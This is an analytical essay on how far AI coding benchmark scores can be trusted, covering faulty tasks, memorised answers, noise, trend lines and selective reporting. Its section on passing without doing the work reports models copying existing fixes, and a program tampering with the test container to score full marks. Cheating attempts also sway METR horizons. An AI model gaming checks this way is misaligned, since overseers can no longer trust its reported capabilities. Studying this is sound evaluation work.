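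OpenAI found evidence of memorisation in earlier models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called edit_only that the task description does not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

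OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the fix and might have revealed it, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can use the audit to correct a score or a gap between scores.

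### How much of SWE-bench Pro is broken

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents examined these in detail, a researcher judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any faults in those tasks.

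Some of these faults raise scores. Weak tests, which can pass incorrect work, were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark. The rest of the 249 tasks they flagged make up about 25% of the benchmark. If those tasks rejected all valid work, the highest honest score would be about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so either it passed some of them by guessing, remembering or copying, or the tasks were less broken than the engineers thought.

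OpenAI competes on SWE-bench Pro and published the audit the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Its previous model had done badly on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

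Outsiders had found similar faults before OpenAI did. The day after OpenAI's February recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The audit found many tests that barely checked the required feature. One task's tests pass only if an "is not one of" operator wrongly returns false for a value that is not in the list. A reader who audited the whole public set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, reported the problem to the benchmark's repository and got no reply. Scale Labs' own account of the benchmark describes three human checkpoints, including one for the relevance and reliability of the tests.

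Later reviews set different standards. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) explains that *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a revised version of the benchmark, starts from 119 publicly reported problems. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, excludes only tasks with published evidence of a fault. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to grade the quality of each task's tests and kept tasks that scored at least 80 out of 100. In the most thorough review, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging problems that an automated audit had flagged.

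| Review of the 731 public tasks | Tasks repaired, excluded or judged broken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, on SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 102 | 14% |
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 | 15% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34% |
| *SWEPatchTest*, quality score only | 270 | 37% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 480 | 66% |

The reviews agree that the benchmark has many faulty tasks but disagree on how many, largely because they define faults differently. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, also counts instructions that give away the tests. The exact number hardly matters for judging a small lead, because a two-point gap on 731 tasks is about 15 tasks, and even the smallest count of faulty tasks in the table is 102.

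### Tests that accept wrong work

Tests that are too weak are harder to notice than tests that are too strict, because nobody complains when a solution passes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a project that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified and regraded the thirty highest-scoring submissions. The new tests rejected about 20% of the solutions the old ones had accepted, which would reduce a score of 79% to about 63%. All thirty submissions changed rank, but the median gap between neighbours was one task, so almost any change in grading would have reordered them.

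Correcting other faults raises scores. Liu and colleagues cite an automated audit that found quality problems in more than a quarter of the Verified tasks, and filtering out those tasks raised the mean score by 9.9%.

The newer benchmarks have weak tests too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checked official tests with deliberately wrong solutions, such as a reference fix with one line missing. It reports that tests accept wrong work in 6 of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks and in 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks. The DeepSWE result is surprising because the model that graded tests for *SWEPatchTest* approved 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. Tests can evidently look sound when read and still accept wrong solutions.

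Agents may rarely make the mistakes that these tests miss, so we cannot tell from the counts how many points any model gained. But six tasks are worth 9.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 there by 2.1 points at launch.

### What changed when Terminal-Bench repaired 28 tasks

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before and after its repair, which shows how faulty tasks can affect a ranking. Of the 28 tasks repaired for version 2.1, 57% had instructions that did not match the tests. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the release. In 29%, the agent had too little memory, time or another resource. Some tasks had more than one fault.

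Snorkel AI lists results for 14 of the agents. The table shows six of them, with their places among the 14.

| Model and harness | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 76.0% | 77.3% | 1st to 2nd |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 73.3% | 79.1% | 2nd to 1st |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminus 2 | 63.0% | 70.7% | 4th to 3rd |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | 5th to 8th |
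| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | 7th to 4th |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% | 14th to 14th |

The 14 agents gained 4.8 points on average. Two tasks about programs that must run in two languages account for 1.8 of those points, because their pass rates rose by 84 and 74 points. Pass rates fell on 11 of the 28 tasks, in some cases because the repair made the tests stricter.

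The overall order of the 19 agents changed little, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means the two orders are identical). Buchanan and colleagues called the ranking "stable" in an earlier abstract, but in the full paper, from November 2026, they warn that comparisons between nearby agents can depend on the version. A high correlation is easy to get when scores range from below 40% to above 75%, even if many neighbouring agents swap places.

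In the swap at the top, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.7 points before the repairs and trailed it by 1.8 points afterwards. Chance may have contributed, since that 4.5-point swing is a little under two standard errors if all four scores are as noisy as typical leaderboard entries.

On version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.9 points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. After the benchmark was revised, it scored 6.3 points higher in Claude Code. Chance cannot plausibly explain this reversal, so faulty tasks were partly responsible for Claude Code ranking last among nine harnesses on version 2.0.

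Weak agents gained little or nothing from the repairs, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard and they rarely solved them anyway. The Terminal-Bench team reports that every task was solved at least once after the repairs. This is evidence against the possibility, considered earlier, that 8% of the tasks in version 2.1 are impossible to pass.

The repairs raised resource limits only enough for the reference solution to finish comfortably. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the normal time, most of the 20-point gap between Codex and Terminus 2 with GPT-5.4 disappeared. A tight time limit can therefore make a slow agent look incapable, even on sound tasks.

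### Passing without doing the work

Reward hacking is when an agent satisfies the checks without doing the intended work. It was common enough on SWE-bench Pro to distort scores badly. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts. Cursor develops its own coding model, so it has an interest in showing that rivals' scores are inflated. But Artificial Analysis had also seen models copy solutions, and it removed SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in June 2026 for that reason.

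The 63% overstates the effect on the score, since the model could have solved some of those tasks without help. A better measure is how far the score falls when the evaluator blocks access to the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a fall of 21.5 points for the open model GLM-5.2. A gap of that size could appear between two models that are equally good at programming if only one copies answers.

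A leaderboard that relies on tests alone counts a copied answer as a pass. An evaluator can instead count it as a failure or leave it out, the same options that apply to attempts a fallback model finished. The evaluator first has to find the copied answers, usually by having another model read the logs, and that model can be wrong. Few benchmarks measure reward hacking reliably, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which rebuilds 89 Terminal-Bench tasks so that software can detect reward hacking.

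Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has graded in a separate container, which prevents agents from cheating by modifying the container where the tests run. Zhang and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a program used this method to score 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The Terminal-Bench team also keeps the agent's files, so it can regrade old attempts after repairing a test.

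An agent can still look up the answer when there is a second container. Terminal-Bench allows internet access because real work usually does, and instructs agents not to search for solutions. The team calls this "surprisingly effective" but gives no figures in its announcement. The team also tests each new task with an agent that tries to cheat. DeepSWE's leaderboard runs have no internet access, which prevents agents from finding answers online but makes the work less realistic.

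### What the remedies cost

Private tasks protect best against memorised and copied answers. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the 276 private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%, so GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points became a deficit of 2.9. Both models may have scored lower on the private tasks because they could not rely on memorised answers, but those tasks may also be harder. With only 276 private tasks, the 2.9-point deficit is less than one standard error if the scores are independent. Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them. The reviews of SWE-bench Pro above cover only the public tasks, and the private ones may have the same faults.

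New tasks keep models from relying on memorised answers for a while, but scores on them can't be compared directly with earlier results. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, although the product had not changed, and overtook Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. The Decoder attributes the change in ranking to the switch of benchmark.

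Repairing a benchmark continuously keeps most of its tasks but creates several versions with nearly the same name. Researchers can report a SWE-bench Pro score on 731, 642 or 618 tasks, and the three percentages are not comparable. Repairs can also favour whoever asks for them. Z.ai contributed to the fixes for 11 of Terminal-Bench's 28 repaired tasks, and its GLM models compete on the leaderboard. The faults it reported may all be real, but a developer has more reason to report a test that wrongly rejects its model's work than one that wrongly accepts it.

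Numbered benchmark versions with a public list of changes let readers see these effects, and researchers can measure them by running the same agents on both versions. These reruns are expensive for long tasks. Once a developer withdraws an old model, it can't be rerun, so it has no scores on later versions.

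## Judging the size of a step against the trend

Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November 2026 and reported that it scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, up from 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to TecAdmin (2026). Artificial Analysis describes version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 with updated tests. The gain of 38.8 points is almost twice GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. But it only brought Google's model to about the level Astra had reached ten weeks earlier, and by November several models scored well above that.

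### Catching up and moving ahead

A developer that starts far behind can make a large predecessor gain without taking the lead. If $A$ is the new model, $A_0$ its predecessor and $B$ the best rival, then

$$S(A)-S(A_0) = \big[S(B)-S(A_0)\big] + \big[S(A)-S(B)\big].$$

The first bracket is how far the developer trailed before the release, and the second is the rival margin. Astra gained 20.6 points over Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Sol had trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 18.5 points, so the best score available from any company rose by only 2.1 points. Of the other 18.5 points, 15.3 brought OpenAI level with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released six weeks before Astra. OpenAI's customers still got the whole 20.6-point improvement.

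It can also be unclear which earlier model to compare a new one with. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score as 67.6%. That is 11.8 points above Claude Fable 5.1, the previous model in the same line. But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in between, with a score of 66.4%, so its best score rose by only 1.2 points. Both comparisons are legitimate, but adding Fable 5.2's 11.8 points to the gain Opus 5.5 had already made counts most of the progress twice.

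The calculated gain also depends on the source of the older model's score. Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench Science, Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. OpenAI lists the same score for the newer model but 21.4% for the older one, which makes the gain 3.3 points larger.

Neither measure accounts for time. Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a "small Intelligence gain" over Gemini 4 Carbon, but the two releases were eight days apart. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at intervals of 77, 56 and 75 days. A company that releases a model every ten weeks will show smaller steps than one that releases a model every year, even if both improve at the same pace. A reader can allow for this by calculating a third quantity,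 the gain beyond what the trend predicted for the release date.

### Five leading scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0

The next table shows how the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose in 2026. The first three scores are from OpenAI's launch table, and the last two are Anthropic's results as listed by thezvi.

| Model | Release date | Score | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 52.6% | |
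| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 55.8% | +3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 57.9% | +2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 66.4% | +8.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 67.6% | +1.2 |

Under the assumptions used earlier, the difference between two scores on these 66 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points if each model makes five attempts per task. Three of the four gains are too small to distinguish from run-to-run noise, but the four total 15.0 points, almost seven standard errors.

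The total gain is clearer than the individual gains because errors in the intermediate scores cancel. If Astra scored two points too high by chance, its gain over Fable 5.1 is two points too large and Opus 5.5's gain over Astra is two points too small. Only errors in the first and last scores affect the total, so its standard error is still about 2.2 points. Small gains can therefore add up to solid evidence of progress, even when it is unclear which release was responsible.

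The 15.0-point total would probably also hold on other tasks of the same kind. The standard error rises to about 5.6 points after allowing for task-sampling noise, assuming that the models' results are as correlated as those of the top two on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The total is 2.7 standard errors, but even Opus 5.5's 8.5-point gain is only 1.5.

How fast this progress looks depends on the starting date. The best score rose from 52.6% at the end of August to 66.4% on 22 September, a gain of 13.8 points in about three weeks. (The gain is 14.1 points with Anthropic's own figure for Opus 5 and 12.5 with the leaderboard's.) Over the next seven weeks, the best score rose by 1.2 points. Over the 108 days between the releases of Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, it rose by an average of about four points a month. This average is the fairest of the three figures because its start and end dates were not chosen to make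 progress look fast or slow, but five scores over three and a half months are too few to establish a trend.

Combining scores from different sources adds more uncertainty. In Artificial Analysis' own tests, the best score rose from 59% for Astra in September to 67.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in late November, broadly in line with the developers' figures. But its top three, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, included no Claude model. Artificial Analysis had earlier scored Claude Fable 5.1 about four points lower than Anthropic did. A similar difference would put Fable 5.2 at about 64%, just below third place, though Artificial Analysis may not have included it.

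### The November releases on other benchmarks

The three large American developers all released leading models within nine days in November, and the models' ranking depends on the benchmark. In the next table, Fable 5.2's Terminal-Bench score comes from Anthropic's own test, and the other two models' scores come from Artificial Analysis. The last two columns show the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from the research company SemiAnalysis.

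| Model | Release date | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Epoch index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 67.6% | 173.4 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 65.2% | 169.8 | 10.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 64.1% | | 19.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest of the three scores on Terminal-Bench and the highest on GDPx. In Artificial Analysis' figures, it scores about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. That gap is 1.8 standard errors with three attempts per task, so the improvement is likely but not certain, even on these exact tasks.

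*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated and argues that GDPx has enough headroom to separate future models. The best score on GDPx rose from 12% for Claude Opus 5.5 on 1 November to 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks later. However, a small lead can be unreliable even on a benchmark with headroom. The top two models are 2.9 points apart, and with 206 independent tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of that difference could be as high as 3.8 points. The paper acknowledges that refusals also lower both models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

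### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Terminal-Bench 4.0 dates from August 2026, so it has no long history to compare a release with. Most benchmarks have this problem because, as Epoch AI points out, they tend to saturate within one to three years. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks. If one model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 connect all three.

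For each benchmark $b$, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve that relates a model's index value, $C$, to its expected score. Such a curve has the form

$$s_b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b(C-d_b)}}.$$

Here $d_b$ is the index value at which a model would score 50%, and $k_b$ is the steepness of the curve. The curve has the same shape as in the Rasch model, but it applies to a whole benchmark instead of a single task. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a small increase in the index raises the score a lot, so the benchmark saturates quickly. A benchmark with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range of index values.

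Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, without an interval for either, so these two models appear to set the scale. One index point is a twentieth of the distance between a leading model of June 2024 and a leading model of August 2025. It does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points on any benchmark.

The best index value rose by about 14.2 points a year between September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, and June 2026. This rate comes from a straight line fitted to the scores of the thirteen reasoning models that set a record in that period. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year.

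### Astra and its successors on the index

That line passes through 165.3 on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Epoch AI gave Astra 167, which is 1.7 points above the line, or about six weeks of progress at the usual rate. The thirteen earlier records typically lie about 1.2 points from the line. Given this scatter, the 95% range for a new record on that day would be about 162 to 168, so Astra was roughly on trend.

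Comparing Astra with a trend line is safer than comparing it with one earlier model, as the next table shows. The expected gain is 14 points a year multiplied by the time between the two releases.

| Earlier model | Index | Days before Astra | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 133 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 86 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 56 | 2.1 | 5.9 |

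Astra improved at 14.5 points a year when measured from GPT-5.5 Pro in April, almost exactly the trend, and at about 39 points a year when measured from Sol. The second rate is higher because Sol did not set a record, so part of Astra's gain over Sol made up for a period when OpenAI's best score had not risen.

The uncertainty in a model's score is about as large as the expected gain from one release to the next. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent models extend about three points to either side. At 14 points a year, a release that arrives 75 days after the last one should add 2.9 points. The index can therefore measure progress over a year or two quite well, but it can barely distinguish a release that is on trend from one that adds nothing.

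Claude Fable 5.2 is the clearest candidate for a step ahead of the trend. Its score of 173.4 is 5.5 points above the trend line's value for 9 November, 167.9, a gap equal to nearly five months of progress. The score is also above the 95% range for that date, which is about 165 to 171. Gemini 4 Carbon, with 169.8 a day later, is inside the range.

Some of Fable 5.2's excess may come from the index, because Epoch AI recalculates every model's value as new results arrive. GPT-5.2 was at 153.3 in the September table and at 155 on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page in November. Of the three other older models on that page, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had also risen, while Gemini 3 Pro had stayed at 153. The four models rose by about one point on average. Lowering Fable 5.2 by one point would still leave it above the range, and lowering it by two would leave it only just above. The next few releases should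 show whether Fable 5.2 is an exception or the start of a steeper trend.

"On trend" means only that a forecaster who already knew the pace would not have been surprised by a release. Such a release can still be important, because the trend itself can be fast. At the older rate of 6 points a year, the rise from GPT-5.5 Pro to Astra would have taken more than ten months instead of four and a half. At a regular pace of 14 points a year, going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to GPT-5's takes about 17 months.

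The size of the step also depends on the index used. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Sol scores 60.9, a gain of 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. The two indices combine different benchmarks, so one can rise by almost six points while the other barely changes. Neither measures coding alone, so a real advance limited to long coding tasks could have little effect on either.

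### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It records how long skilled people need for each task and fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

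METR's time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, so it is well suited to long-term trends. It also supports the Epoch index's main finding that progress has been faster since 2024, though the two measures disagree on how much faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in the index starting in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon starting in October 2024.

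However, the time horizon cannot rank the current leaders because METR has too few tasks that are long enough. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end, a difference of 2.7 doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, the interval would span about 11 months of progress, several times the gap between two releases.

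For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends even more on a scoring decision. From the same set of attempts, METR obtained horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest value presumably counts cheating attempts as failures and the highest counts them as successes. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lowest and highest values are 18 months of progress apart.

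Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists METR among the outside organisations that tested two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before their release, but does not mention a time horizon. Until METR has more tasks that take people several days, its estimate for a new leading model will probably have another very wide interval.

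### A gain well outside the margin of error

Some releases do not need such careful reading. Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test AI models, had already tested Claude Fable 5 on its coding benchmark APEX-SWE when Anthropic released the model in June 2026. The tasks involve either building and connecting systems or diagnosing faults in them. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives these results.

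| Model | APEX-SWE |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.5% ± 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 41.5% ± 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.3% ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% ± 6.5 |

If the margins are 95% intervals, the 20.2-point gain over Opus 4.8 has an interval from about 11 to 29 points. Even if they are standard errors, the gain is 2.3 standard errors from zero. The gain over the rival GPT-5.3 Codex is larger, at 24.0 points. The other four models span only 4.5 points, so this benchmark had not separated the previous leaders.

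The gain also covered more than one kind of task. Fable 5 scored 61.3% on building and connecting systems and 69.7% on diagnosing faults. On diagnosing faults, it was 26 points ahead of Opus 4.8, and no other model had passed 50%. Mercor also found that Fable 5 made an average of 10.4 tool calls in parallel per attempt, while Opus 4.8 made none, and that Fable 5 read whole files far less often. The gains across tasks and the change in how the model worked make a lucky run an unlikely explanation.

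The step looked small when Mercor tested the same release on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of legal, banking and consulting work. Fable 5 scored 45.0% ± 4.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 42.5% ± 4.0, while Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 49.6% ± 3.9. On the Epoch index, Fable 5 was 4.8 points above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier, but only 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro and almost exactly on the trend line. The release was therefore a very large step in one kind of coding but an ordinary step in general capability.

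APEX-Agents also shows that the total score can miss newly solved tasks. Fable 5's overall gain over Opus 4.8 was within the margin of error, but in four runs it solved 246 of the 480 tasks at least once, including eight that no other model had solved, all of them legal tasks.

Luck can also produce such firsts. A model with a 5% chance of passing a task has a 19% chance of passing it at least once in four attempts. With hundreds of tasks, a few of these successes will fall on tasks that other models happened to miss. All eight tasks are in law, which is some evidence against pure chance, but most leading models also scored lowest in law, so it may have had the most unsolved tasks left. Running each model on the eight tasks several more times would show whether the firsts were luck.

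### Which benchmarks a developer shows

A developer tests a new model on dozens of benchmarks and reports a few in the announcement. If it picks those with the largest gains, the average gain in the announcement will be higher than the average across all its tests, even though every number is correct.

Anthropic included Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its launch table for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, but the ten-row comparison table for Claude Fable 5.2 in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* does not include it. Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 in all ten rows, by a median of 8.8 points, though Anthropic used the Mythos version in one of them. thezvi found that many of the results Anthropic left out of the main table showed little improvement.

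| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gain | In the comparison table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | +7.6 | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | +3.6 | Yes |
| CursorBench 4.0 | 60% | 58% | +2 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.6% | 66.4% | +1.2 | No |
| ProgramBench | 85.6% | 91.2% | −5.6 | No |

The two benchmarks in the table show an average gain of 5.6 points, but the average over all five is 1.8 points. A reader who saw only the announcement would overestimate how much better Fable 5.2 is than Opus 5.5 at programming. Anthropic may have had innocent reasons for choosing those two benchmarks, such as the arrival of Terminal-Bench 4.1. It did publish the weaker results, and it kept a row in which Gemini 4 Carbon beats its own model.

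Test settings can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks. Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had helped.

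Excluding the nine tasks has a limited effect because they make up only 7.4% of the benchmark. If Fable scored 60% on the other 113, its score on all 122 would be between 55.6%, with no credit for the nine, and 63.0%, with full credit. Astra's lead would then be between 2.5 and 9.9 points, so the exclusion changes the size of the lead but cannot reverse it. The effort settings also differed, but Fable ran at its maximum and Astra one level below its own, which should not have favoured Astra.

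A practical check is to look up the new model's score on each benchmark that the company used in its previous announcement. The company chose those benchmarks before it knew the new results, so it can't have picked them to make the new model look good.

### Four tests for a large step

The gain must first be larger than the noise. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, with five attempts per task, a difference must exceed roughly 4 points to be significant on the same tasks, and roughly 11 points to support a claim about similar tasks. A release that fails this test may still be a large step, but the benchmark does not provide evidence of it.

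A second test compares the model's score with the score the trend predicts for its release date. The trend line is a better baseline than the last model, which may have been unusually weak. On the Epoch index, a new record would have to be about three points above the line to stand out. This test measures how unexpected a score is, so a model can fail it and still be much more useful than the one it replaces.

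Third, the gain should appear when someone other than the developer runs both models, preferably on a benchmark the developer left out of its announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* shows 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, well ahead of Opus 4.8. Because that benchmark has faulty tasks, Mercor's result is stronger evidence of a large improvement in coding. Mercor's result also has limits, because Mercor had early access to the model and works for the AI industry.

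The last test is whether the model solves tasks that no earlier model could. This is useful near saturation, when most tasks no longer contribute to the gap. A fair test gives each model the same number of attempts and the same budget, and requires the new model to succeed repeatedly. Anthropic's most striking example for Fable 5.2 does not meet these conditions. Journal du Net reports that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours with a team of 1,000 agents, while Opus 5.5 had completed 26% in 18 hours. Fable 5.2 had two thirds more time, and it is unknown how far Opus 5.5 would have got in 30 hours.

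| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond noise | On APEX-SWE, but not on APEX-Agents | Over Sol, but not over Claude Fable 5.1 | Over Fable 5.1, but not over Opus 5.5 |
| Distance above the Epoch trend line | 0.5 points | 1.7 points | 5.5 points, before revisions |
| Independent results | Mercor | Public leaderboard and Artificial Analysis | First on Artificial Analysis' index |
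| Newly solved tasks | Eight legal tasks | Two results on prime numbers | Two open physics problems |

The first row refers to Terminal-Bench 4.0 for Astra and Fable 5.2. The entries in the last row differ in strength because Mercor counted Fable 5's eight tasks, while the other two entries are the developers' own claims and have little to do with programming. For example, OpenAI says Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240.

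Greg Brockman's phrase "generational leap", which Fried quoted, best describes Astra's improvement over OpenAI's own earlier models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It does not fit Astra's performance relative to its rivals or to the Epoch trend. In early September, a two-day-old Claude model was about as good on the same tasks, and a model about as strong as Astra was due according to the trend.

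## What nearly equal scores can hide

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are 3.6 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE, a gap too small to show which is better. Someone who used both would still notice differences that the average score doesn't show. Astra typically finishes a task in about a fifth as many steps, while Opus 5.5 gets more tasks completely right if it can try several times.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

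Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass^k is the share that it solves on all $k$. If an agent has a chance $p_i$ of passing task $i$ and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}.$$

Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k measures how often all k succeed. With one attempt, both equal the ordinary pass rate. Suppose one agent always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four, while a second agent has a 60% chance on every task. Both agents have a pass rate of 60%, and with five attempts per task, the first still has 60% on both measures, but the second has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%.

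Evaluators estimate pass@k and pass^k by counting the possible groups of k attempts. If an agent passes a task on three of five attempts, there are ten ways to pick two of those attempts. Nine of the ten pairs contain at least one pass, so the estimate for pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs contain two passes, so the estimate for pass^2 is 30%. For Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness, Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

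Models that solve nearly the same share of tasks at least once can differ widely in the share they solve every time. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that involve a series of requests to web services, with five attempts at each task. The share of tasks solved at least once differed by only 7 points between the best and worst models. The share solved all five times differed by 44 points, far above the noise floor of about 7 points.

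The two leaders on ExpertCrowd-SWE even swap places, in the results Vrdoljak and colleagues report.

| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Average score of the best attempt out of five | 80.9% | 71.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit on all five attempts | 9 | 15 |
| Average standard deviation within a task, in points | 13.6 | 7.3 |
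| Median steps per attempt | 160 | 33 |
| Median time per attempt, including grading | 80 minutes | 36 minutes |

Someone who can run an agent five times and pick the best result would prefer Opus 5.5, whose lead grows from 3.6 to 9.5 points. But that requires a reliable way to check the results, and few users have anything like the benchmark's hidden grader. Someone who will use the first result without much testing has more reason to choose Astra.

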